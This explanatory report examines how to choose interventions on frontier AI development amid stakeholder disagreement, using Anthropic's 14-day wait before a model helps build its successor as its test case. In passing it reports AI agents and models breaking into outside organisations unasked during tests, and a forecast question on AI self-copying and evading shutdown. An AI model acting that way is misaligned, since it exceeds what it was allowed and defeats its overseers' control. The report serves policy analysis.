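# Choosing interventions on frontier AI development when stakeholders disagree about safety

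## The decision, the parties and the case used throughout

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. A few companies do most of that work. The American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, and several Chinese developers are trying to catch up. These companies, and the governments that might regulate them, repeatedly have to decide whether to continue, slow down, test more, restrict some use of a system or stop. An intervention is any technical measure, company rule, standard or law meant to change how frontier AI is developed or released. A stakeholder is a person or organization that affects such a decision or is affected by it, including those with no say in it. Stakeholders disagree about how dangerous the work is, what matters most and who should decide, but companies and governments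 have to make these decisions despite the disagreement.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic adopted a rule to wait 14 days before using a new model to help build that model's successor. This decision is a good test case for methods of choosing interventions when stakeholders disagree about safety. The question of whether to wait is simple and the rule imposes a fairly small burden, but most of the larger disagreements about AI bear on it.

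### How a model gets built, and where an intervention can take hold

In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text, code and other data through a network and adjusts the network's numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next piece of data well. This takes weeks or months on a large computing cluster. A second round of training turns the predictor into a system that can hold a conversation, write software or work through a long job alone. Much of this round is reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts tasks and a grading program rewards successful attempts. The developer then tests the resulting model for skill and for danger. Its staff begin to use the model, a step known as internal deployment, before the developer releases it generally to customers. The stages overlap in practice, since a company can test and use early versions while training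 continues.

Internal deployment is the stage that matters most for the waiting question, because researchers then use the new model to help develop the next one. Taken far enough, this practice becomes recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with less and less human work. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a long passage in which Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, treats RSI as a spectrum. At one end is routine help, such as code that filters training data. At the other end is a model that builds its successor, which builds the next, with no human intervention or understanding. Amodei calls this "full RSI" and says that AI cannot yet do it, but thinks it may soon.

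An intervention can act at any of these stages, and Anthropic's measures of autumn 2026 affect most of them. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company moved the start of its next pre-training run from November to January, set the waiting period after training, delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* also describes restricted computing clusters for training and running the most sensitive models. This measure applies across stages and makes the weights harder to steal.

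What an intervention can prevent depends on the stage at which it applies. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents from the preceding months in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into outside organisations. The best-documented cases happened while the companies or their contractors were testing the models, so a rule that governed only release to customers would not have covered them.

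### Who can impose one

A developer can restrict itself faster than any other party can restrict it, but it can lift those restrictions just as quickly. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic describes its November measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

Industry agreements raise problems under competition law because rivals who agree to hold back a product look much like a cartel. Amodei has asked for antitrust waivers for that reason. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the companies need not wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work on safety standards, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Boston 25 News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* describes two less demanding proposals. Musk would give competitors a week or two to examine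 each new model, on the theory that rivals have the skill and motive to find faults. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wants a standards body, probably funded by industry, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers.

As of December 2026, the law gives governments limited power over the waiting question. The strongest instrument is the European Union's AI Act. As Business Standard summarises it, the Act obliges providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks, test the models adversarially, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under the Act, it can demand information, evaluate a model, require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict or recall a model from the European market, and fine a provider up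 to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. But the Act applies mainly to models that are put on the market. Its recitals exclude, with some exceptions, models used for purely internal processes, which comes close to describing a new model that a company uses to develop its successor. It is unsettled how far the Commission's power to require risk reduction extends to a company's own research.

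The US Congress has passed no frontier AI statute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents; the New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Business Standard notes that neither these laws nor the European one limit how quickly models can improve themselves. President Trump has signed executive orders to restrict state regulation and has preferred voluntary arrangements, including one in which developers let intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release, according to TVW, Washington State's public-affairs broadcaster. The companies have also signed a voluntary White House accord on policing themselves.

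International instruments are even less developed. After their September summit, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI risks and a mechanism for notifying each other of incidents. The Free Press Journal reports that the status of both is unclear and that the two countries' economic negotiators do not appear to have held a follow-up meeting at the Asia-Pacific summit in November.

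For now, the decision about waiting is almost entirely the developer's. No federal, California or New York authority in the US has a clear power to order a waiting period, and the EU would have to interpret its powers broadly to order one.

### The two announcements of 30 November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation on companies at or near the frontier and listed the voluntary steps Anthropic was taking in the same direction. Parekh's account and a sequel, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, give the details of each principle.

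| Principle | What a law would require | Anthropic's voluntary counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use; disclosure of serious incidents | Risk reports that the company publishes |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by an agency or a licensed third party, with government power to block a release or an internal training run | An agreement of October 2026 for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to assess its models and safety practices |
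| Embedded evaluators | Outside assessors who work inside the company with access like an employee's | First evaluators at work |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen | A waiting period of 14 days |
| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment beyond set capability thresholds without matching safety and security | Next pre-training run delayed by at least six weeks; general releases paused |

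Parekh reads the second and fifth principles together as something close to a licence to train, and thinks this far-reaching idea drew the least attention. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the first three principles would have much effect. He argues that the large companies already test their models and that a company could game a risk report if it wanted to. A federal version is still far from becoming law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but a bill would still need the President's signature.

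Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities before using it in research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security researchers can use it from the first day. Amodei says that the company may lengthen the waiting period, and that even a short one prevents a new model from immediately working on the next generation. The exemption for safety and security research may matter as much as the delay, since it gives safety researchers a two-week head start with the company's strongest model.

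The rule's effect depends heavily on how the company interprets it. The company has to judge whether a model advances the frontier and which research improves capabilities. Much research, such as work on a better grading program or faster training code, improves capabilities and also serves other purposes. If researchers use early versions of a model while its training continues, a time period that starts at the end of training does not cover that use.

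Whether 14 days is a long wait depends on how often new models arrive. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer finishes a frontier model every 91 days. The 14-day wait Anthropic adopted would then take up about 15 percent of the cycle, and would only delay a model's help in developing its successor. The 90-day wait Amodei wants in law would take up nearly all of the cycle, so a model could barely help with its successor and would first be of real use on the one after.

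Hours later, OpenAI published its own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It contains no waiting period. OpenAI proposes limits on how capable AI systems may become relative to people, which can rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. It also proposes that a developer may pass each successive capability threshold only after showing that sufficient safeguards are in place. The essay says the test for the first threshold should be monitorability, which is roughly whether people can still follow what a model is doing and catch it when it goes wrong.

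OpenAI favours perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as a measure for defining thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a passage of N tokens (words or fragments of words), it is exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the i-th token given the ones before it. A value of 8 means that the model's average uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among eight equally likely next tokens, and lower values mean better prediction. Perplexity is easy to compute and hard to dispute within one company. Companies can compare their figures only if they use the same text and correct for differences in how they split it into tokens. Better prediction also does not translate directly into greater danger.

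The companies disagree most about who should do the enforcing. Parekh points out that Amodei wants a role for Congress and for an agency that can stop a training run, while the OpenAI essay mentions no role for government. This is a little odd, since OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety requirements in September.

A developer facing the waiting question in December 2026 therefore has at least five options: use the new model at once, wait 14 days, wait 60 to 90 days, wait until a safeguard condition is met, or stop building successors.

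### What the parties want, and why

Anthropic's case for slowing AI development is that extra time is more valuable now than it was a few years ago. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that began the argument, Amodei (2026) says that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because people could learn little about controlling strong models from the weak ones available then. He argues that they can learn this from current models. He was alarmed that AI had begun to speed up AI research, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He still rejects a halt because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first and believes that careful developers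 can build it safely.

The evidence for the first of these developments is real but a little weaker than the headlines suggest. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Business Standard reports more carefully that the models were getting better at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI assistance was one factor. On that reading, nobody has isolated how much of the speed-up a waiting period could remove.

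OpenAI's first concern is control. Its essay argues that even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding, so building good intentions into a model is not enough. The company also has a commercial complaint, which outsiders can check. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models without knowing whether its rivals kept to comparable standards, and it says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A shared standard would keep a careful company from losing ground to less careful rivals.

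In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had made the same point in a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They want the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories argue that each company and each country faces pressure not to slow down alone, so the option has to exist before anyone needs it. Dean Ball, who signed, says in a post quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* that he has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed, which is a reason not to treat a company as a single stakeholder.

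Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, still opposes a coordinated slowdown. His best argument is that safety is becoming a selling point. Customers will not hand their affairs to an agent they cannot trust, so a laboratory that neglects alignment (the work of making a system act on human values and intentions) will fall behind, and one whose model does harm faces heavy liability. Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown* reports that Meta delayed its Muse models over safety and security concerns, though no one required it to. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, likewise wants existing liability law applied before anyone writes new rules, according to TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over ‘AI doom’ fears* (2026). The argument from market pressure is strongest for products and weakest for internal use, where a laboratory has no customers to lose.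 Muse itself broke into another company during a test in August, before market pressure could have had any effect.

The US administration puts the race with China first. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, also makes a sharper argument, reported by Huang and Isaac in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*. He says nothing prevents the companies from slowing down on their own, so demanding their preferred regulations in exchange amounts to blackmail of the public. Anthropic's 14-day wait partly supports him, since the company adopted it without a statute. But his point has a limit, because Amodei thinks an adequate wait is four to six times as long and has not adopted one alone. Amodei puts the American lead over China at six to twelve months in most cases. Waiting 14 days would barely reduce that lead, though waiting 90 days for every new model might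 reduce it noticeably.

Senior Chinese advisers see no reason to slow AI development because two American executives have asked. At a forum in Hong Kong after the November essays, Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that development was paramount. He would restrict systems that exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, but not AI progress in general. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, gave a better reason, arguing that evidence and market forces should set the pace rather than powerful figures with vested interests. He cited civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with steady innovation, and called for mandatory incident reporting. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated, said that a developer may not know in advance when a model will cross its limit,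 which is a difficulty for any threshold scheme, including OpenAI's. None of the three speaks for the Chinese government.

For those who want a halt, all these schemes only change the speed of work that should not be happening. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, told TVW that the field aims to build AI far smarter than all humans and does not know how to do that safely. If he is right about present methods, a delay helps only if somebody uses it to find better ones. Olle Häggström scorns the 14-day wait because it adds up to so little. If six more generations of models separate the present from the point of no return, and nothing advances during each wait, the rule delays that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days. The 60-to-90-day version would delay it by 360 to 540 days, which is harder to dismiss. Both figures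 are generous, since researchers can keep using older models while they wait to use the newest one. Häggström's deeper, moral objection is that a company which thinks it may be on course to destroy the world should take every chance of delay, whether or not its rivals do the same.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks talk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown. He sees capture and centralised control as the biggest danger, because he expects AI to mediate nearly all the information people receive. He would see a licensing agency and a few approved laboratories as a step towards that outcome. Others who disagree with him about the technology share part of this worry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants regulation and considers an unregulated race the worst available arrangement, but objects to letting the company that is winning the race design the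 rules. Microsoft's Satya Nadella supports deliberate pacing but says that a handful of entities must not control it.

Others put present harms first. TVW reports that some sceptics think doomsday scenarios distract from more immediate effects and could lead to rules that favour the largest companies over smaller competitors. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors made the fuller case in 2023, in reply to an open letter that asked for a six-month pause. They wrote that the harms are already here, in exploited workers, appropriated data, a flood of synthetic media and concentrated power, and that they come from identifiable companies that a regulator could hold to account today. On this view, a two-week wait inside Anthropic hardly matters, because it protects no workers or artists and uses up political attention that might have protected them.

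### Six questions for whoever decides

A developer or regulator who takes all of these people seriously has to answer the following, in roughly this order.

1. What do the parties actually disagree about? Zuckerberg and Amodei may differ on a fact, namely how well liability works, while Scher and LeCun differ on what the danger is.
2. What kind of problem is this? The planners Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber gave the name "wicked" to policy problems whose very statement is in dispute and which have no final or testable solution, and such problems call for different handling from merely difficult ones.
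3. Which reasons support and which undercut each option, and where are the cruxes, the questions whose answers would change a party's view of which option is best?
4. How do the five options compare when nobody agrees on the probabilities or on how much weight each concern deserves?
5. Who should make the decision, and on what terms could those who lose the argument still accept it?
6. How can the developer try a waiting period in limited steps, and what findings should lead it to continue, lengthen or abandon the wait?

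## Finding out what the parties disagree about

The dispute over whether a developer should wait before using a new model involves several kinds of disagreement. Research can settle some of them, but it cannot determine how much a month of faster medical research is worth or make people who distrust a company believe its promise. A developer or regulator should therefore separate these disagreements by kind before commissioning studies or calling meetings.

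### A sorting procedure

1. Ask each party separately which option it prefers and why. Write each reason as a single sentence that the party accepts as its own.
2. Match up the sentences that conflict. Set aside pairs that only sound opposed, such as "AI already harms workers" and "AI might one day kill everyone", which can both be true.
3. Put the test questions below to both parties about each conflict. Begin with the meaning of words, because people who use a word differently will give misleading answers to everything else.
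4. Ask which conflicts would disappear if another one were resolved, and concentrate on those that would remain.
5. Show both parties the result and correct it where they say it misstates them.

| Possible source of the conflict | Test question | Example from the waiting dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "safety" | Do they still disagree once each has restated its claim without the word? | "Safer" can mean fewer break-ins during tests or a lower chance of extinction |
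| Facts | Would they still disagree if this were known? | How much the newest model speeds up work on its successor |
| Values | If they expected the same consequences, would they still choose differently? | How much delay to useful products a small cut in a terrible risk is worth |
| Interests | Would each take the same view if the gains and losses fell on someone else? | A company that is behind gains when the leader waits |
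| Trust | Would they accept the same evidence or promise from another source? | Anthropic itself decides which models its rule covers |

A single conflict can have several sources. "Facts" here includes forecasts and claims about causes, which matter far more in this field than facts about the present. The question about interests is the hardest to use, because few people can say honestly what they would think if they had nothing at stake. A better guide is whether a company changed its position when it gained or lost ground on its competitors, though a claim that serves a company's interests can still be true.

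Polls give some idea of the public's values. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten US adults call it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many want it to protect the country's workforce. Only about half say the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. The US administration puts competition with China first. A better estimate of the American lead over China would probably not resolve this disagreement, because much of it is about priorities.

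### Two documents about safe AI

Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, finds that two US policy documents use "safe" in different senses. One is the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, whose first principle is "Safe and Effective Systems". The other is SB 1047, a bill on safe innovation for frontier models that California's legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

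The Blueprint follows conventional safety engineering, in which a system is safe if its risks stay within acceptable limits under ordinary operating conditions. It counts discrimination and bias among those risks, and its remedies are narrow use of data and independent audits. SB 1047 mainly aimed to prevent certain models from causing mass casualties or very large financial damage, including through malicious use far outside ordinary conditions.

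A model could therefore pass one standard and fail the other. A program that screens job applications and marks down women would be unsafe under the Blueprint and of no concern under SB 1047. The reverse is true of a chatbot that treats ordinary users fairly but could help a skilled attacker make a biological weapon. Supporters of the two texts could agree on everything this chatbot does and still disagree about whether it is "safe".

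Wang calls safety a "boundary object", an idea loose enough for different communities to share without agreeing on a definition. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the word to cover civil rights, job losses and biosecurity, and a narrower term might have lost the order some of its supporters. But a broad term also hides choices about whose safety comes first. Kamala Harris, then vice-president, made this point at the British AI safety summit in 2023, when she suggested that deepfake abuse is existential for the woman who suffers it.

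Hung (2025), in *Breaking Down AI Safety*, proposes discussing each risk separately, in addition to the broad summits. This should help people who misunderstand each other, but it will do less for those who already understand each other and disagree about which risk should get funding.

A 10 percent chance of "catastrophe" can also mean very different things in different surveys. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds, with outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses counting as catastrophic. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 percent chance of reaching that level by 2030 under business as usual. In the AI Impacts survey, AI researchers instead estimated the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", as quoted in *Large language models put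 existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

Even a shared definition may be too vague. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 online poll of 103 AI researchers. About 26 percent said that recursive self-improvement already existed, while 35 percent thought it was between three and 25 years away. The poll's definition required only that the process continue with reduced human intervention, without specifying how much reduction was needed. The sample is too small to show what researchers in general believe, but the split suggests that a law imposing a waiting period for self-improvement would need a more precise definition.

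### Where opinions about AI risk part

In *Why They Disagree* (2026), the management scholars Koçak, Puranam and Truong tried to locate these disagreements by analysing 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show popular with AI researchers and executives. Language models summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI and broke the arguments into premises, each of which was a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim or a value judgement. Two models worked independently and a third reconciled their results.

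The system then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments on the same topic and looked for claims that could not both be true. It marked a disagreement as a "root" if it would remain after the others were resolved. On existential risk, this produced 9,182 pairs of arguments, 82 percent of which had contradictory conclusions. The table compares how often each type of premise occurred with how often it was the root of a disagreement. Definitions make up the small remainder.

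| Type of claim | Existential risk: premises | Existential risk: roots | Jobs: premises | Jobs: roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI can be controlled. LeCun thinks gradual development and countermeasures will keep it manageable, while Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible. They disagree about whether capabilities will grow slowly enough for safety work to keep up and whether society could recover from a serious failure. In another debate, on AI companions, about a third of the disagreements were over values, because the speakers differed on what a good human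 relationship is. However, the sample was small, and the share was not statistically significantly higher than expected.

One objection is that transcripts make conflicts of value look rarer than they are, because speakers leave their values unstated. Koçak and colleagues reply that their system fills in missing premises, and that it supplied 42.5 percent of the value judgements this way. They add that an experiment in which opponents talked for weeks supported the same conclusion. This partly answers the objection. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the reconstructed arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, although approving someone else's reconstruction is easier than producing it independently.

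A bigger problem with applying the result to the dispute about waiting is that the guests were mostly discussing how dangerous AI is, while a decision also depends on how much danger people will accept and what they would give up to reduce it. The five types of premise also don't cover interests or trust, and few podcast guests say that their shareholdings influence their views.

In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the experiment in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published in March 2024. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. Staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in the effective altruism movement had suggested the worried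 experts. The participants read, argued, made forecasts and looked for questions that might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31.

The worried group and the sceptics hardly converged. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after GPT-4, not to anything the sceptics had said. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

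Timing explains more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, at 88 and 90 percent. They also gave similar odds of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, 40 percent among the worried and 30 percent among the sceptics. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. The study is good evidence that able people can understand each other and still disagree widely, but its 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed, so it is weak evidence of how common either view is.

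### What evidence has narrowed

Forecasts about the near future are the easiest to reconcile. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a panel's answers from April and May 2026 about the length of software task, measured in human working time, that AI could complete with 80 percent success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. Their answers differed more on when AI would reach eight hours, with forecasts of 2030, 2028 and 2037 respectively. Near-term forecasts can also be checked against outcomes fairly soon. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters were about right on benchmarks for 2025 and too low on revenue.

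Evidence has done much less to resolve the long-term questions. The latest AI Impacts survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, was sent to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that about 10 percent replied, leaving 1,580 usable responses. The median estimated probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3 percent. Researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. The answers also predate the break-ins of 2026.

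The median risk estimate can rise without people agreeing more. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a Swedish newspaper's November 2026 poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Three mathematics professors put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 60 to 80 percent, some respondents called it low, and others said nobody knew enough to give a number.

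We also can't infer which policy a person wants from the probability they give. When AI Impacts asked respondents which pace of AI progress over five years would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose faster, 29 percent the current pace and 34 percent slower. But 51 percent had put the risk of the worst outcomes at 10 percent or more. At least a third of that group therefore did not choose a slower pace, since only 34 percent of all respondents did. Some of them may doubt that slowing down would help, which is a belief about causes. Others may accept the risk for the sake of the benefits.

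One persistent disagreement is about what counts as evidence. The worried group in the 2023 experiment gave weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, and the sceptics wanted demonstrations. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* reports the same split in September 2026. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute insisted that claims about extinction must be falsifiable, while Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called extinction the most likely outcome. More data will not settle the disagreement until both sides have said what the data would have to show.

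Koçak and colleagues recommend research to address disagreements about causes and forecasts, and translation, reframing or negotiation for disagreements about values and definitions. This advice is sensible, but their study did not test whether it works.

### Finding a crux and ranking several

You can find a crux by taking a party's main reason and asking, "If you learned that this was false, would you choose differently?" If the answer is no, the reason is not a crux, even if the party repeats it often. If the answer is yes, the next step is to look for something observable that would show whether the reason is true, and to ask the other party the same questions.

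The next step is to estimate how far an answer would move each party. Let p be a party's present probability of a catastrophe, q the chance it gives to a positive test result, and p₊ and p₋ its probabilities after a positive and a negative result. For a consistent party,

p = q·p₊ + (1 − q)·p₋.

Suppose a party thinks a catastrophe has a 10 percent chance of happening and a test has a 20 percent chance of coming out positive. A positive result would move its estimate of catastrophe to 40 percent, and a negative one to 2.5 percent. The average is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 10 percent, as it has to be, because a party that expected its estimate to rise on average should already have raised it. A weaker test, with the same chance of a positive result, would move the estimate to 11 or 9.75 percent, which also averages to 10. But the expected movement is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 7.5 = 12 percentage points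 for the strong test and 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4 points for the weak one. Only the strong test is worth running, because the weak one would barely change the party's estimate whatever the result.

Tests as good as the strong one are rare. Rosenberg and colleagues compared each question with an oracle that would reveal whether AI causes a catastrophe. For at least half the participants in each group, the best question was at least 5 to 10 percent as informative as the oracle. The strong test above would score about 30 percent if information is measured as the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Measuring information this way reproduces their figures.

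A large shift in a party's probability matters to a decision only if it changes the party's choice. If the party would support a 90-day wait at any probability above 1 percent, even the strong test would not change its choice. One sceptic in the 2023 experiment said that policy should be the same for a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying as for a 25 percent chance, so most of the gap between the two groups was not a crux for that person.

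A test can also inform both parties without bringing them closer on average. Suppose that a sceptic starts at 1 percent, also gives the strong test a 20 percent chance of a positive result, and would move to 3 percent if the result is positive or 0.5 percent if it is negative. The gap between the parties, now 9 points, would grow to 37 or shrink to 2, so the average gap would still be 9 points (0.2 × 37 + 0.8 × 2). When two parties give each result the same probability, and one will remain more worried either way, the average gap in percentage points cannot shrink. To narrow a dispute, the parties therefore need questions on which they predict different results.

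The best such question in the 2023 experiment was whether METR or a similar group would find before 2030 that AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow a typical pair's gap from 22.7 to about 21.5 points. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the forum LessWrong pointed out that one of the question's criteria, infiltrating secure computing clusters, looked much harder to meet than the others. Parties need to agree on what counts as a positive result before the test, or they will argue about it afterwards.

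The parties can then drop any candidate crux that could not change a party's preferred option. They can rank the rest by how far they expect the answer to shift views, favouring cruxes on which they predict different results and moving down any that would cost too much to investigate or be resolved only after the decision. For the 14-day wait, a good candidate is whether two weeks of safety research with a new model turns up serious faults that earlier tests missed. The developer can find out within one or two models. Learning whether AI will cause extinction by 2100 would shift views far more, but nobody can find that out in time. Forecasts that depend on the pace of AI progress help to fill the gap. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts expected cybercrime losses by 2031 to be about 52 percent higher if AI progressed rapidly than if it progressed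 slowly. This is a judgement about two hypothetical scenarios, and a two-week wait would have a far smaller effect.

### Signs of a wrong diagnosis

A dispute is probably about values or interests when studies accumulate without changing anyone's mind, or when a party gives up a refuted reason but keeps its conclusion and offers a new reason. The first sign is the most common. If Olle Häggström thinks a company should take every chance to delay, whatever its rivals do, a third study of how much ground it would lose to them will not change his mind. In either case, the regulator should stop paying for research and start negotiating.

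Bargaining over a fact is a mistake. If an evaluator finds that a containment system fails in 10 percent of attempts and the developer says it never fails, agreeing on 5 percent makes no one safer. Parties who sign a text quickly and then quarrel over how it applies to the first case probably never agreed on what its words meant. When each side attacks a test's methods only after the result goes against it, the problem is likely to be distrust, and a different tester may help more than a better test. A simple way to check what kind of disagreement it is is to have each party write down, before a test, what it would conclude from each possible result. If a party then doesn't draw the conclusion it wrote down, the source of the disagreement may have been misidentified.

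Some critics reject this exercise because they doubt that anyone can separate facts from values. Calling a system "safe" both describes it and expresses approval of it. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that even accepting a scientific hypothesis involves a value judgement, because how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. When a regulator calls a question factual, it also shifts the decision to experts, and the people who bear the risk lose their say.

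These criticisms are largely right, but the procedure doesn't need a perfect separation to work. It only has to split a mixed claim into parts that need different treatment. Evaluators can report how often a test would pass a dangerous model and how often it would hold back a harmless one, and people accountable to the public can decide which error is worse. Koçak and colleagues similarly split a dispute about jobs between Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio. Both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will spread without new policy, which evidence could settle, and about what society owes to those who lose, which evidence could not settle. Some claims can't be split, such as whether an AI companion offers real friendship. In those cases, a regulator should record both descriptions and leave the choice between them open.

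## Testing whether the problem is a wicked one

Horst Rittel, a design theorist, and Melvin Webber, a city planner, set out their theory of wicked problems in 1973, when many American cities were fighting over freeways and urban renewal. They thought planners had done well with engineering tasks, such as paving streets and supplying clean water, but had failed when they applied the same methods to poverty and crime. Rittel and Webber called a problem tame if it has a clear task and a clear sign of success, as problems in engineering and chess do. A planner who wants to reduce crime first has to decide what the problem is, and people with different values will decide differently. A plural society has no undisputed public good, so the planner can't calculate the best policy. Rittel and Webber concluded that the search for a scientific basis for social policy was bound to fail.

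Better measurements alone will not determine how long to wait before using a new model if that question is wicked. If it is tame, a regulator who treats it as wicked will spend years consulting on something an evaluator could have measured in a month.

### The ten properties

In the table, the problem is what a developer should do about new models that can help build their successors. The 14-day wait is one attempted solution.

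| Property | What Rittel and Webber meant | Does it hold here? |
|---|---|---|
| No definitive formulation | People cannot state the problem fully without already having a solution in mind | Fully. Someone who favours waiting asks how fast models improve, and someone who favours thresholds asks whether people can still follow what a model does |
| No stopping rule | Nothing in the problem tells planners that their work is done | Fully. Each wait ends after 14 days, but nothing shows when the company could drop the rule |
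| Solutions are better or worse, not true or false | People judge a solution by different standards | Partly. How much delay to accept is a judgement, but whether Anthropic kept its rule is a fact |
| No immediate or ultimate test | Consequences keep spreading long after the planner acts | Partly. Faults that researchers find during the wait count at once, but nobody can observe the effect on the risk of catastrophe |
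| Every solution is a one-shot operation | Planners cannot undo an attempt and try again | Hardly at all. The company can change the length with the next model |
| No complete list of solutions | Nobody can prove that the list of options is complete | Partly. The main options are few, but they have endless variants |
| Essentially unique | One difference from earlier cases may outweigh all the similarities | Partly. Engineers have long used computers to design computers, though not ones that might take over the design |
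| Symptom of another problem | A larger problem lies behind each one | Fully. Competition between companies and countries makes waiting costly |
| The explanation determines the remedy | Several causes can explain the same trouble, and each points to a different cure | Fully. Fast progress may come from AI assistance or from more computing power |
| The planner has no right to be wrong | Planners answer for the harm their mistakes do, whereas nobody blames a scientist for a refuted hypothesis | Partly. A useless 14-day wait costs little, but wrongly trusting a model could cost a great deal |

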